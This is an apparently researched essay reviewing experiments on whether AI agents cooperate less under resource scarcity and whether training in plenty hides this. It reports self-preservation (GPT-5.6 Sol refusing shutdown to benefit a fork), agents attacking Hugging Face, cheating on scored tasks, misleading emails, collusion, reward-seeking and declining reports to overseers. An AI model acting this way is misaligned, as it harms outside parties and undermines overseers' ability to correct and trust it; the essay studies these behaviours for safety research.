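These agents had limited time and tasks of their own, and no researcher had designed the situation to produce a sacrifice. This well-documented case is therefore a counterexample to any claim that agents always put their own tasks first when resources are limited. But cooperation among agents isn't always good for other people, since about 700 of these agents went on to attack an outside company, Hugging Face.

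These cases can't show how common such sacrifices are. METR analysed only agents that had used the message board, a small minority of those in the test, so its sample leaves out agents that kept to their own work. The investigators also had to rely heavily on AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable, to read the enormous volume of records. The test had no comparison group with more time or easier tasks, so we can't tell whether pressure made sacrifice more or less likely.

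Some of the sacrifices may also have been smaller than they seem. METR notes that agents sometimes took these risks when they believed the scoring system would disqualify them anyway. Those agents had little left to lose, much like the hurried agents in *SCARCE* that gave up slots they couldn't use. Many agents also had tasks that were impossible to complete honestly, so they too would have benefited from a way to cheat that worked for everyone.

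Sociologist Or Rubin of Tel Aviv University, quoted by i24NEWS, offers three hypotheses about the cause. Training may make models so agreeable that they give in to repeated requests, models may have absorbed examples of solidarity from human writing, or developers may have rewarded groups of agents for shared success. The case of the agent that gave up its running time after repeated urging fits the first hypothesis most directly, but a single case can't rule out the others.

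## Why does cooperation fall when it does?

Cooperation may fall for at least five reasons, and several can apply at once. The agent may be responding sensibly to changed incentives, or planning badly. It may be imitating how people in hardship behave in the texts it learned from, or reacting to wording that doesn't change the substance of the situation. Or it may have a disposition to cooperate that fails under pressure. Each explanation implies a prediction that the others don't.

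| Explanation | What should happen if it is right |
|---|---|
| Changed incentives | Cooperation falls only where the payoffs make it a losing choice, and returns once new rules make it pay, even if the shortage continues |
| Poor planning | The agent also wastes a limited resource when it has the resource to itself |
| Imitation | A story about hardship changes behaviour even when nothing is scarce, in the direction such stories usually take |
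| Sensitivity to wording | Behaviour shifts when the wording changes but the payoffs and the story don't, and in no consistent direction |
| A disposition that gives way | An agent that bears a real cost for others in safety refuses the same cost under pressure, across many games and wordings, although it can plan and the incentives are the same |

### Wasting a budget with no rivals

The benchmark *R³-Bench* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, August 2026) tests planning under shortage with no other party involved. A model receives six problems in mathematics, programming or abstract reasoning, and one budget for all of them. The budget limits either the length of its output or, if it has tools, the number of actions it can take. Three problems are easy, two are medium and one is hard, but the model isn't told which is which. The budget is 20 or 80 per cent of what the same model uses when it has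 no limit.

They also ran each model on each problem separately, at several budget levels, and used the results to calculate how many problems the model could have solved by dividing the shared budget in the best way. That number was higher than the model's actual score in 71 of 72 comparisons and equal to it in the other. With 20 per cent of its usual budget and no tools, GPT-5.5 solved an average of 0.34 out of six abstract reasoning problems, when it could have solved 1.94 with the best division.

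Annotators examined why models with tools missed problems that were within budget. At the 20 per cent level, the most common cause for four of the six models was having spent the budget on other problems. This accounted for 42 per cent of such misses for GLM-5.2, 59 per cent for Claude Opus 4.8, 66 per cent for GPT-5.5 and 95 per cent for Tencent's Hy-3. At the 80 per cent level, the most common cause for four models was stopping after partial progress.

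Without tools, models tended to use more of their output on the problems that appeared earlier, though the order was random. Under strong pressure, they used between 20.5 and 52.9 per cent of it on the first problem, compared with an equal share of 16.7 per cent. If half goes to one problem, the other five get a tenth each on average. Agents that overfish in the first month make a similar mistake, but these models had nobody to exploit, so selfishness can't explain their uneven split.

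Bad planning can't explain the whole gap, because the best division relies on results that a model couldn't know in advance. But even an equal split beat the models' own choices for at least three of the six models without tools at the 80 per cent level. Shortage isn't the only cause either, since the larger budget narrowed the gap in only 23 of 36 comparisons. One simple remedy, making the model try every problem before spending more on any of them, raised DeepSeek-V4-Pro's programming score from 2.60 to 4.10 but lowered Hy-3's abstract reasoning score from 1.22 to 0.48.

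*R³-Bench* shows that recent models can fail under shortage through poor planning alone. Poor planning is a likely explanation for a particular collapse if the same model also mismanages the same resource by itself. By that test, it is a good explanation for many of GovSim's emptied lakes, but not for Borah's "kings", whose models nearly always chose sustainably when tested alone.

### Does reasoning make agents selfish?

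If agents cooperate because they haven't worked out that defecting earns them more, better reasoning should make them cooperate less. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang et al., 2025) found this pattern in a public goods game played by seven copies of one model over 15 rounds. In each round, an agent gets 20 tokens, joins one of two groups and decides how much to contribute to that group's pot. The software multiplies the pot by 1.6 and shares it equally within the group. If all seven agents join the same group, an agent gets back only 1.6/7 ≈ 0.23 tokens for each token it contributes.

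In one of the groups, members can also spend tokens to reward or punish each other. Each token spent on a reward gives another member 1 token, and each token spent on punishment takes 3 tokens from them. The prompt gives the agents no goal. The software shuffles their labels every round, so they can't build a relationship with a particular partner. Free riders in the table are agents that contributed 5 tokens or fewer.

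| Model | Reasoning model? | Average contribution | Free riders | Chose the group with sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | No | 18.7 | 0% | 100% |
| GPT-4o mini | No | 14.9 | 0% | 59% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | No | 14.3 | 0% | 98% |
| GPT-4o | No | 13.7 | 0% | 98% |
| o3-mini (high effort) | Yes | 12.6 | 30% | 70% |
| o3-mini (medium) | Yes | 11.1 | 0% | 100% |
| o3-mini (low) | Yes | 9.3 | 7% | 43% |
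| o1-preview | Yes | 9.2 | 51% | 48% |
| o1-mini | Yes | 5.4 | 69% | 28% |

The reasons agents gave fit the incentives explanation. One o1-mini agent wrote that contributing nothing would maximise its own payoff, while Llama agents wrote about raising the project's earnings and influencing others. But the o1-mini agents earned less by pursuing their own payoff, averaging 39.8 tokens a round against 46.8 for the Llama agents. If everyone contributed fully, the average would be 52.

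The prompt's wording is a weaker explanation here, because Llama still mostly cooperated and o1-mini still mostly defected when the prompt was rewritten as a narrative and the game's parameters were changed. The role of reasoning is less certain, because reasoning models also differ from the others in much of their training. In addition, o3-mini contributed more at higher reasoning effort, though its high-effort version and o1-preview had only one run each. All of these models are now old, and nothing in the game became scarce.

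### Rules that make cooperation pay

Among newer models, reasoning no longer separates those that cooperate from those that defect. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, tested six models in four social dilemmas, including a three-player public goods game and a prisoner's dilemma with T = 3, R = 2, P = 1 and S = 0. When agents played a game only once, five of the six models, including two non-reasoning models, defected nearly all the time. The exception was GPT-4o.

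The prompt partly explains the low cooperation in *CoopEval*, because it instructed every agent to maximise its own points. GPT-4o free-rode about 80 per cent of the time in *CoopEval*'s public goods game, but it contributed most of its tokens when Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues set no goal. The two games also differ in other ways, so the instruction may not explain the whole difference.

Tewolde and colleagues then kept the selfish instruction and changed the rules in four ways:

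- **Repetition.** The same players meet again with a probability of 80 per cent after each round, and can see the last three rounds.
- **Reputation.** Partners change every round, but each agent sees its new partner's recent record. In a fuller version, it also sees the records of that partner's earlier partners.
- **Mediation.** An agent can hand its move to a mediator whose plan is public. For example, the mediator might cooperate for both players if both delegate, and defect for a player that delegates alone.
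- **Contracts.** Agents can agree beforehand on payments that depend on what each of them does.

Agents propose the mediators and contracts themselves and vote on them. For example, two agents might sign a contract under which a lone defector gives the cooperator 2 points. Defecting against a cooperator then earns 3 − 2 = 1, and cooperating with a defector earns 0 + 2 = 2. So cooperating earns 2 points whatever the other agent does, and defecting earns 1.

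The table shows how much of the possible gain from cooperation the agents achieved, where 0 means everyone defects and 100 means everyone cooperates. The last column comes from a simulation in which models that earn more become more common.

| Rules | All six models equally common | After selection for high earnings |
|---|---|---|
| One game, no additions | 7 | 2 |
| Reputation, fuller records | 23 | not tested |
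| Reputation, partner's record only | 32 | not tested |
| Repetition | 59 | 99 |
| Mediation | 70 | 100 |
| Contracts | 80 | 100 |

This is the clearest evidence for the incentives explanation. The models and their goal stayed the same, but most models switched from defecting to cooperating once cooperating benefited them more. In their written reasoning, they mostly cited self-interest.

But the agents didn't follow incentives perfectly. In theory, all of these rules can sustain full cooperation, yet reputation achieved less than a third of that level. Under reputation, agents cooperated more when another round was less likely, when they should have cooperated less. They also cooperated less with partners that had just cooperated than with partners that had no record. Under repetition, changing the chance of another round between 70 and 90 per cent made no difference. This is consistent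 with self-interest, because all the probabilities tested were above the threshold for sustaining cooperation in this prisoner's dilemma, which is (3 − 2)/(3 − 1) = 0.5.

de Melo, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation*, included a useful control, the "harmony game", in which cooperating always earns a player more. Claude 4.6, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2 cooperated almost every time, while three older models did so less reliably. Some defection by older models was therefore probably confusion. In a 20-round prisoner's dilemma, some of the newer models kept cooperating to the end and others systematically defected in the last round. An agent that cooperates only to protect its later earnings would do exactly that.

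### When rules hold cooperation up

Cooperation that depends on rules lasts only while the rules make defecting less rewarding than cooperating. Suppose a shortage raises the temptation T in *CoopEval*'s prisoner's dilemma from 3 to 5. Under the same contract, which makes a defector pay 2, defecting against a cooperator now earns 5 − 2 = 3, while cooperating still earns 2. To prevent this, the payment has to exceed T − R, which has risen from 1 to 3. A contract that worked perfectly before the shortage would therefore fail, even though the agents' preferences had not changed.

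Good behaviour under such rules is also weak evidence about how an agent will treat anyone the rules don't protect. Two agents with a contract can cooperate at a customer's expense. Tewolde and colleagues warn that these mechanisms could support collusion.

The practical advantage of a contract is that the system's designer can raise the payment without retraining a model. But someone must be able to enforce the contract, and a shortage that left agents unable to pay would make it ineffective. For example, a fine of 3 points would do little to deter an agent with 1 point left.

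### Shortage or a bad memory?

Depletion usually comes late in a run, when agents have also seen many rounds of one another's choices. *The Memory Curse* (Liu, Li and colleagues, May 2026) shows that seeing a long record of past choices can reduce cooperation by itself. Two or three copies of a model played one of four social dilemmas for up to 500 rounds, with a 99 per cent chance of continuing after each round. The payoffs never changed and no resource ran out. The researchers varied how many past rounds the agents could see, from none to 80.

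Once agents could see at least two past rounds, cooperation in 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game fell as the visible history grew, and in the other ten it stayed at 95 per cent or more. The table gives cooperation rates for four combinations. In the trust game, one player chooses whether to invest and the other chooses whether to share the return.

| Model and game | No history | 2 rounds | 10 rounds | 80 rounds |
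|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, prisoner's dilemma | 47% | 92% | 23% | 21% |
| Llama 4 Scout, public goods | 4% | 83% | 63% | 46% |
| Gemma 3 12B, trust game | 1% | 51% | 32% | 10% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, public goods | 3% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The content of the record of past rounds mattered more than its length. In the trust game, Liu and colleagues replaced 78 of the 80 visible rounds with invented rounds of mutual cooperation, and cooperation recovered substantially in all five models they tested.

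An agent that has seen many defections has some reason to expect more, so part of the decline could be a sensible response. But it should rarely give up when the chance of another round is 99 per cent. With the payoffs used earlier (R = 6, P = 2 and S = 0), an agent loses 2 points by trying once to restart cooperation. If the attempt works, the agent gains 4 points a round for an expected 99 further rounds, or 396 points. The attempt is worth making if its chance of success is above 2/396, or about 0.5 per cent.

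Written reasoning often made the decline worse. In the game where it had the largest effect, Llama 3.3 70B cooperated 100 per cent of the time without written reasoning and 6.9 per cent of the time with it. Liu and colleagues suggest that agents use the reasoning to list past defections, which makes retaliation easier to justify.

They also trained Mistral 7B on examples of forward-looking reasoning from the public goods game. With 80 rounds visible, its cooperation rose in all four games, by 15 to 79 percentage points. Since 98 per cent of the training examples ended in cooperation, the model may have learned to cooperate regardless of its reasoning.

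When cooperation falls late in a commons simulation, the cause can therefore be the shortage, the record of what others did, or both. In OpenHarvest, every trial began with a full orchard, so the record more likely explains why Claude Opus 5.5 stopped limiting how much it took. In the energy reserve, agents couldn't see what others had taken, so a memory of defections can't explain the depletion. Either cause could explain the rising bids of the coding agents in *SCARCE*. An experiment could separate the two by giving some agents a low stock and a record without defections, and others a full stock and a record of defections.

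### How people respond to scarcity

People don't consistently become selfish in a shortage, so a model that imitates them wouldn't necessarily do so either. The research review *Why scarcity can both increase and decrease prosocial behaviour* (Civai, Elbaek and Capraro, 2024) proposes that scarcity draws attention to the missing resource and leaves less capacity for careful thought. Whether people then cooperate depends partly on whether cooperating helps them get that resource back. During the Covid-19 lockdowns, people who mainly missed their freedom cooperated less, while those who mainly missed other people cooperated more.

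Afghan farmers were less likely to punish unfair behaviour in the lean season than after the harvest. Civai and colleagues link this to villagers knowing that they may need leniency themselves. A simpler reason is that punishing costs money. In two experiments in *When resources run short*, people who experienced scarcity also spent less on punishing unfair offers, and the effect was still there two months later. The evidence is mixed on whether scarcity makes people favour their own group. People who feel poor tend to favour local charities over international ones, but Thai rice farmers favoured their own group more after the harvest than before it.

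Lasting differences in wealth have a small effect on how much people help others. *Wealthier people are slightly more prosocial according to large meta analysis* (Kara-Yakoubian, 2025) describes a study by Junhui Wu and colleagues that combined more than 1,100 results on social class and helping. According to the study's abstract, reproduced in a research digest by IFP (2025), the correlation between class and helping was 0.079 when people gave up actual resources and 0.039 when they only stated an intention to help. The larger correlation accounts for about 0.6 per cent of the variation between people. Social class also reflects much besides scarcity, such as education.

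### How people respond to higher stakes

*Stake size effects in Ultimatum Game and Dictator Game offers* (Larney, Rotella and Barclay, 2019) combined 31 studies with 3,233 participants. In both games, one person proposes how to divide a sum with another. The other person can refuse in the ultimatum game, leaving both with nothing, but must accept in the dictator game. The paper measured the effect of larger sums by d, the difference between the average shares offered from larger and smaller sums, divided by how much individual offers vary.

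Stakes had almost no effect on offers in the ultimatum game (d = 0.02). In the dictator game, people offered a smaller share when more was at stake (d = 0.14). If offers followed a bell curve, a random person dividing the smaller sum would offer a larger share than a random person dividing the larger sum about 54 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent if stakes had no effect. The effect in the dictator game grew with the difference between the sums.

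The evidence from social dilemmas is similar but thinner. Larney and colleagues cite a study that found no effect of stakes on cooperation in a public goods game. *Moral Bargain Hunters Purchase Moral Righteousness When it is Cheap* describes an American game show, based on a single prisoner's dilemma, in which people cooperated about equally often for $200 and for $16,000. But *Correlates of Cooperation in a One-Shot High-Stakes Televised Prisoners' Dilemma* (Burton-Chellew and West, 2012) found less cooperation for larger sums in the British show *Golden Balls*. Contestants weren't assigned their stakes at random, so other differences between games may have contributed.

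### Are agents imitating people?

Some agents respond to stakes far more than people do. Grok's cooperation rate swung widely when Han and colleagues rescaled the payoffs, whereas imitation of real human behaviour would predict a small, fairly steady change. Agents also don't enforce cooperation as people do. In the human experiment that Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues adapted, participants punished 1.66 times for every reward, while every model rewarded more often than it punished.

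But a language model learns from descriptions of people, including novels and news reports, which may not match how people behave in laboratories. A famine in a novel may involve more betrayal, or more heroism, than a real one. None of these experiments compares agents' choices with such descriptions, so imitation remains the least tested of the five explanations.

The clearest hint of imitation is that GPT-4o attacked less often when told the situation was a game, though this could also reflect a general sensitivity to wording. One way to distinguish the two explanations would be to tell agents with full supplies that they are living through a famine, and agents in a real shortage that they are balancing accounts. If the agents are imitating, the famine story should change their behaviour even without a shortage.

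### Which explanation fits which result?

No single explanation fits all the results, and several of them leave at least two possibilities open.

| Result | Explanation it favours most | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|
| Agents drain an energy reserve that can't replace what they take | Poor planning | Impatient selfish agents would drain it about as fast |
| Agents stop doing favours when they have few turns | Changed incentives | A weak disposition to help |
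| Newer models defect in single games but cooperate under contracts | Changed incentives | The instruction to maximise points may hide a disposition |
| Cooperation jumps up and down as payoffs are rescaled | Sensitivity to wording | Models may have learned a distorted version of human reactions |
| GPT-4o attacks less when the prompt mentions a game | Sensitivity to wording or imitation | Chance, with six trials per version |
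| "Kings" empty a pool that would have earned them more | A disposition that gives way | Poor planning in the new role, and power changed rather than scarcity |
| GPT-5.6 Sol won't shut down to benefit a fork | A disposition that gives way | Changed incentives or sensitivity to wording |

GovSim's collapses, the crimes in *Emergence World* and the vending-machine agents' misleading emails don't show which explanation is right, because none of those studies varied scarcity alone. In DECIDE-SIM, the worst offenders did much of their harm even when resources were plentiful, so most of it can't be explained by a fall in cooperation.

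GPT-5.6 Sol comes closest to what the disposition explanation predicts, because it treated a fork as its equal only while its own survival was safe. It refused to shut down to let the fork earn 10,000 credits, and the future earnings it would have lost would have to be very large to explain that choice. If Sol earned 100 credits every round and paid 10 in upkeep, it would need more than 110 rounds to net 10,000.

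Wording is harder to rule out as a cause, because Sol often did yield to a "continuation" that differed only in name. Sol's disposition to cooperate may depend on that one word, or it may fail whenever survival is at stake. Only tests with many more wordings could show which.

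## Does training in conditions of plenty hide how agents behave in shortage?

If some agents do stop cooperating under pressure, their training may explain why developers don't find out sooner. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks, software scores the attempts, and an update makes the higher-scoring behaviour more likely. The explanation is a chain of four claims about this process:

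1. Training rarely includes rival claims on a limited resource.
2. When there is enough for everyone, a kind policy and a selfish one earn the same reward.
3. Training therefore makes neither policy more common.
4. In a shortage the two policies act differently, so an agent's behaviour there reveals which one it learned.

### Right behaviour, wrong goal

The chain is a special case of goal misgeneralisation, a term Langosco and colleagues introduced in 2022. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) defines it as a learned policy achieving the intended objective in training but pursuing a different one in use. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) describe the standard example, in which an agent was rewarded for collecting a coin at the right-hand end of a video game level. The coin was always there during training, so "get the coin" and "run to the right" earned the same reward. When the experimenters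 moved the coin, the agent still ran to the end of the level.

A fishery with plenty of fish has the same ambiguity. An agent that takes what it wants will catch as much as one that takes what it wants only if enough fish will remain. Their catches differ only when fish are scarce.

Langosco and colleagues also described capability misgeneralisation. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) summarises this as a matter of how competently an agent pursues its targets, not whether they are the right ones. An agent that miscalculates how much it can sustainably catch has failed in this way.

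Language models can misgeneralise goals too. *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026) trained models on multiple-choice questions whose correct answer was always A. Every training label was accurate, but the models learned to choose the position instead of working out the answer, and their behaviour also shifted on data outside the training set. The paper cites a 2023 experiment in which models saw a prompt full of examples with the answer A. Their accuracy fell by up to 36 per cent, and they wrote justifications for A without mentioning the pattern. This second experiment suggests that an agent's stated reasons may not reveal the rule it follows, though neither experiment involved cooperation.

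### What an average conceals

Suppose an agent cooperates in 99 per cent of cases when resources are plentiful and 40 per cent when they are scarce. If a fraction q of cases is scarce, its average is

0.99 × (1 − q) + 0.40 × q.

| Scarce cases | Average cooperation | Failures per 1,000 cases |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 99.0% | 10 |
| 2% | 97.8% | 22 |
| 10% | 93.1% | 69 |
| 30% | 81.3% | 187 |

If resources are scarce in 2 per cent of test cases but in 30 per cent of cases in use, the agent fails more than eight times as often in use as in the test, although the agent has not changed. The cause is a distribution shift, a difference between the situations in a test and those an agent meets later.

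An agent that cooperated 99 per cent of the time in both conditions would score only 1.2 points higher on this test than the first agent. In a test of 1,000 cases, the first agent would cooperate in about 8 of the 20 scarce ones, and the second in nearly all of them. Scoring the scarce cases separately would make the problem obvious. If the test included no scarce cases, no analysis of the scores could reveal it, just as the energy reserve couldn't distinguish generous from selfish agents at a ratio of 0.8.

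### Does training leave shortage out?

Most available descriptions of multi-agent training involve teams with a common goal. *Avalon-M1* (Zarov, Course and colleagues, 2026) reports that Moonshot trained only the agent that assigns work in Kimi K2.5 and left its helpers unchanged. It also reports that the developer of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash added a bonus for collaboration and a penalty for delay to the team's reward. Zarov and colleagues themselves give every agent in a team the same credit for the team's total reward, while *s³* (2026) uses the team's best outcome.

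An agent that shares its teammates' reward has little to gain by taking something they need, but it can still face scarcity. In Avalon-M1, teams work against a deadline, and some tasks involve betting or trading with money that can run out. The agents therefore experience scarcity in training, but mostly without rivals who are left with less when the agents take more.

Training practice also seems to be changing. Bronson Schoen of Apollo Research, a company that tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour, thinks OpenAI's o3 almost certainly had no multi-agent training but presumes that newer models do. OpenAI has also added to its training a small amount of data that tests traits such as concern for human welfare "under pressure, ambiguity, or competing incentives". The resulting model improved on dozens of other evaluations, including tests of deception and harmful advice. Models can therefore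 be trained to behave well under pressure, and the improvement can extend beyond what they were trained on, though a model giving advice under pressure isn't necessarily competing for a shared resource.

It is plausible that training rarely includes competing claims on a limited resource, but evidence from a few systems can't establish this for the whole industry.

### When does equal reward mean no selection?

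In a common form of reinforcement learning, a model attempts the same task several times, and software compares the results:

advantage = (reward − group average) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards.

Updates make attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) uses an equation from population genetics to predict how common a behaviour becomes from the average advantage of the attempts that contain it. Applied to the reward itself, the equation is

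dR/dt = κησ,

where R is the average reward, σ is the spread of rewards within a group, and κη is a constant for the training method. If resources are so plentiful that every attempt earns the full reward, σ is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. Zarov and colleagues discard groups of this kind.

Usually, though, rewards vary for other reasons. Suppose a model makes 16 attempts at a programming task and stops to help another agent in eight of them. If six attempts in each half succeed, helping has an average advantage of zero. If the time spent helping reduces the successes in that half to five, the average advantage is −0.13 for helping and +0.13 for not helping. Training then makes helping less common, even though no resource was short. The claim that kindness and selfishness earn the same reward in plenty is true only if kindness does not lower the reward. When the whole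 team shares the reward, helping can instead earn more.

A trait can also spread without earning any reward itself. In a simulation in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026), reward depended only on the quality of an action. A second trait still became more common when it tended to accompany good actions and less common when it tended to accompany bad ones. The paper predicts these changes with the Price equation from evolutionary biology, in which a trait's average level changes according to its covariance with success.

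The paper also notes that training cannot select for or against a trait that no attempt displays. An agent trained entirely in plenty never has to choose whether to take less from a failing lake. Rewards therefore can't affect that choice directly, but they can affect habits that might influence it later, such as answering other agents' messages or finishing as fast as possible. So equal rewards don't directly select for kindness or selfishness, but training may still change how an agent behaves in shortage.

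### Shortage in the text models learn from

Before reinforcement learning, a language model learns from human writing, which often describes shortage. History books cover famines and rationing, news reports cover bankruptcies, and novels include people who share their last food and people who steal it. So even if every later training task offers plenty, the model has already been trained on accounts of shortage.

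Unlike the agent that ran past the coin, a language model may respond to shortage much as it would have before later training, if that training gave it no reason to prefer one response over another. Its response could be generous or selfish, or could depend on how closely the situation resembles a familiar story. Developers still wouldn't have seen this behaviour, as the hypothesis holds, but it would be wrong to assume that training in plenty had taught the model to be selfish.

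The *Beam Model Technical Report* finds that a model's behaviour before reinforcement learning helps predict its behaviour afterwards, although how often a behaviour occurs can change dramatically during training. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* uses a simple mathematical model to illustrate "rich-get-richer" dynamics, in which the starting point shapes the result of later training.

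Researchers could test part of this question without training a model. The open model Olmo 3 has published versions from before and after reinforcement learning. If both versions took similar amounts from a scarce fishery, reinforcement learning would have changed that behaviour little. If the later version took more, training in plenty might have created or strengthened the tendency to take more, rather than only hiding it.

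Shortage doesn't always change how agents behave. Six of the eleven models in DECIDE-SIM showed no significant change under scarcity, and most models in the collective-risk dilemma contributed about the same regardless of the danger. Some models may have learned to show restraint, cause harm or contribute a fixed amount whether or not resources are plentiful.

### What happened when training rewarded the team

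Avalon-M1 provides the most detailed record of how cooperation changes during multi-agent training. The model, Avalon-M1-Mini, has 120 billion parameters and plays every member of an organisation in which a chief executive can hire up to eight specialists. The agents share files and a message board. Zarov and colleagues first trained a base model on examples from GLM-5.2, then trained it for 200 steps across 147 environments.

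In those environments, the share of team attempts in which a specialist planned or offered to help a teammate rose from 10 per cent to nearly 60 per cent. The researchers then tested ten versions of the model, saved between steps 50 and 200, in games it had not been trained on.

In a public goods game without punishment, agents contributed 49 per cent of their tokens at training step 50, 81 per cent at step 100, 31 per cent at step 150 and 51 per cent at step 200. Every version began generously, but nobody contributed in the final round in 23 per cent of runs at step 100 and 71 per cent from step 150 onwards. When agents could punish each other, they contributed between 94 and 97 per cent throughout training.

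Cooperation also declined in the stag hunt, a game about trust. Each of eight agents can hunt a stag, which requires at least six hunters, or take a hare worth a guaranteed 4 tokens. Everyone does best if they all hunt the stag, and an agent gains nothing by abandoning a successful hunt. The share choosing the stag fell from 98 to 56 per cent. If each of the other seven agents independently chose the stag 56 per cent of the time, a hunter would have the five partners it needs only about a third of the time. Agents that take the hare because they doubt the others can therefore make those doubts correct.

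The agents' reasoning fits that account better than it fits growing selfishness. By the later versions, nearly all of them mentioned the safety of the guaranteed payoff, while openly self-interested language did not increase. In another game, the share of tokens that agents spent on harming a rival team fell from 56 per cent to about 2 per cent, then rose to 10–12 per cent.

The agents' caution may have come partly from the training method. For some long tasks, including trading, Zarov and colleagues used a formula meant to make agents more averse to risk. A general habit of avoiding losses could have spread from trading to the stag hunt. This is conjecture, since they did not do a second training run without the formula.

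Two tests came closer to shortage. In one, a fishery, agents at every stage asked for between 1.00 and 1.06 times the sustainable quota, and the stock never collapsed. But the prompt stated the quota, so the agents didn't have to work it out, and the researchers did not compare richer and poorer lakes.

In the other test, eight crew members had too little air, and two had to leave for the rest to survive. Enough agents left in time in all 270 runs up to step 190. Unnecessary deaths fell from 0.73 per run at step 50 to 0.20 at step 200. But at step 200, the crew ran out of air in two of 30 runs, after most of those chosen by a non-binding lottery refused to leave and nobody else volunteered. Agents therefore generally still sacrificed themselves when in danger, but the crew relied on them to carry out a decision that nothing enforced.

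These results partly support the hypothesis. Agents became more helpful in training but less trusting in a game they hadn't trained on, so helpfulness in familiar tasks was a poor guide to cooperation elsewhere. But the results don't show that plenty hid selfishness, because the games did not compare plenty with shortage and the agents' reasoning doesn't suggest a simple shift towards self-interest. Zarov and colleagues conclude that cooperation came to depend more on enforcement or an immediate benefit.

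Agents' behaviour towards people changed in a similar way. In a scenario where agents could take control from a human committee, none did so in 300 runs. At step 50, agents reported concerns to an independent inspector at least once in every run, but from step 100 onwards they did so in at most 7 per cent of runs. Training had offered no reward for reporting to anyone outside the organisation, which Zarov and colleagues suggest as a cause but have not isolated.

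### Adding shortage to training

An obvious remedy is to train agents in situations where kindness and selfishness lead to different results. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) uses the term "proxy-distinguishing" for situations that separate an intended goal from a substitute. Its method selects situations in which an agent has high regret, meaning that its result falls far short of the best it could have achieved.

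Regret is the difference between the most an agent could have earned and what it did earn. If an agent could earn 100 points by conserving a scarce lake but earns 40 by draining it, its regret is 60. Its regret is only 1 in a plentiful lake where it earns 99 of a possible 100, and also in a dead lake where it earns 1 of a possible 2. Choosing training situations with high regret therefore favours the scarce lake, where the agent has the most to learn. If situations were chosen for low earnings instead, the dead lake would be favoured, even though a perfect agent could earn only 2 points there. The paper shows that training on situations with the lowest expected return can still lead to goal misgeneralisation when some of them offer little to gain.

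Ordinary training software may already give agents extra practice in shortage. The system used to train Avalon-M1 favours tasks on which the same model's attempts earn different rewards. If fisheries with scarce stocks were rare in the training data but produced more varied rewards than plentiful ones, such a system would choose them more often than random sampling would.

The reward has to measure the behaviour that developers want. If it counts only an agent's own catch, training in shortage can reward taking as much as possible before the others do. Rewarding the group's catch over many rounds would favour restraint.

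### Could this teach agents to seek reward?

Even with a good reward, an agent might learn to conserve fish only because a grader rewards it for doing so. Researchers call it reward-seeking when an agent pursues whatever the scoring system rewards instead of the task the score is meant to measure. Such an agent would conserve scarce fish in training but might overfish once it believed nobody was scoring the result.

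Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (Teun van der Weij et al., December 2026) introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for measuring the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. Researchers can use it to test arguments about why traits spread.

*Physics of RL* argues that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* gives an intuitive reason: a way of thinking that applies in every environment can be reinforced in all of them, while a rule about fisheries is reinforced only in fishery environments. In the toy model in *Physics of RL*, enough variety in training can make reward-seeking dominate even if it is rare at first. Each tenfold drop in its initial frequency multiplies the variety needed by a roughly constant factor. One reader notes in a comment on the paper that reward-seeking has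 this advantage if it transfers between environments better than a model can learn the separate skills.

On this theory, shortage alone should add little to the danger. Adding one fishery to Avalon-M1's 147 environments would reduce each environment's average share of training from 0.680 to 0.676 per cent. Varying the yield of an existing fishery would not add a new type of task. Adding hundreds of unrelated scarcity games might matter more.

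A successful reward-seeker is a harder problem because it earns full reward whether resources are scarce or plentiful. Training in shortage can distinguish a kind policy from a selfish one, but it can't distinguish either from a policy of doing whatever earns the reward. Varying the resources doesn't solve this unless the agent also behaves the same when its beliefs about the grader change.

Højmark and colleagues tested such beliefs with versions of o3 saved at different points in its reinforcement learning. They used invented documents to teach each version that its grader preferred one thing while another authority, such as its users, preferred something else. Later versions were more likely to follow the grader's preference. Apollo Research concludes that reinforcement learning can increase reward-seeking.

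In December 2026, however, the pseudonymous researcher vigji tried the same approach on Olmo 3 in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* and found no such effect. Reward-seeking also doesn't explain well why agents in the July cybersecurity incident gave up their own chances in order to produce information for others. Schoen thinks it is especially important to explain why those agents didn't act like simple reward-seekers. Adding scarcity to training might teach reward-seeking, but no experiment has shown that it does.

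### The missing comparison

No published study appears to train otherwise identical models in plenty and in shortage and then compare their cooperation. The nearest match is *s³*, which compares models trained in teams with a model trained alone on the same reinforcement learning budget. That comparison can show what team training adds, but not whether training in plenty hides how agents behave in shortage. Avalon-M1 has no comparable model trained alone.

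A direct test could start with one open model and train four groups of copies:

| Training group | Demand-to-yield ratio |
|---|---|
| Plenty | 0.5 to 0.9 |
| Shortage | 1.1 to 1.5 |
| Mixed | 0.5 to 1.5 |
| Control | No shared resource |

The first three groups would read the same instructions about the same fishery, and training would reward the total catch over a whole run. The researchers could then repeat the experiment with rewards for each agent's own catch, to see whether what the agents learn comes from the shortage or from the choice of reward.

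In plenty, many sets of attempts would earn identical rewards, and the model would learn nothing from them. Even if every group played the same number of games, the plenty group might therefore differ just because it had learned less. To avoid this, the researchers could mix the same unrelated tasks into every group's training and match the number of updates that use sets of attempts with differing rewards.

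Researchers would also need to train several models per group, because a thousand games with one model can't show whether another training run would produce the same result. Suppose they trained four models in plenty and four in shortage, and each model trained in shortage later cooperated more than every model trained in plenty. If the type of training made no difference, this would happen by chance one time in 70. Testing each model at several stages of training would matter too, since Avalon-M1-Mini's public goods contributions fell by 50 percentage points between steps 100 and 150.

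The final tests would use a new resource, new wording and a wide range of ratios. Each model would also manage the resource alone, to check whether it could plan well enough to preserve it. The competing explanations make different predictions:

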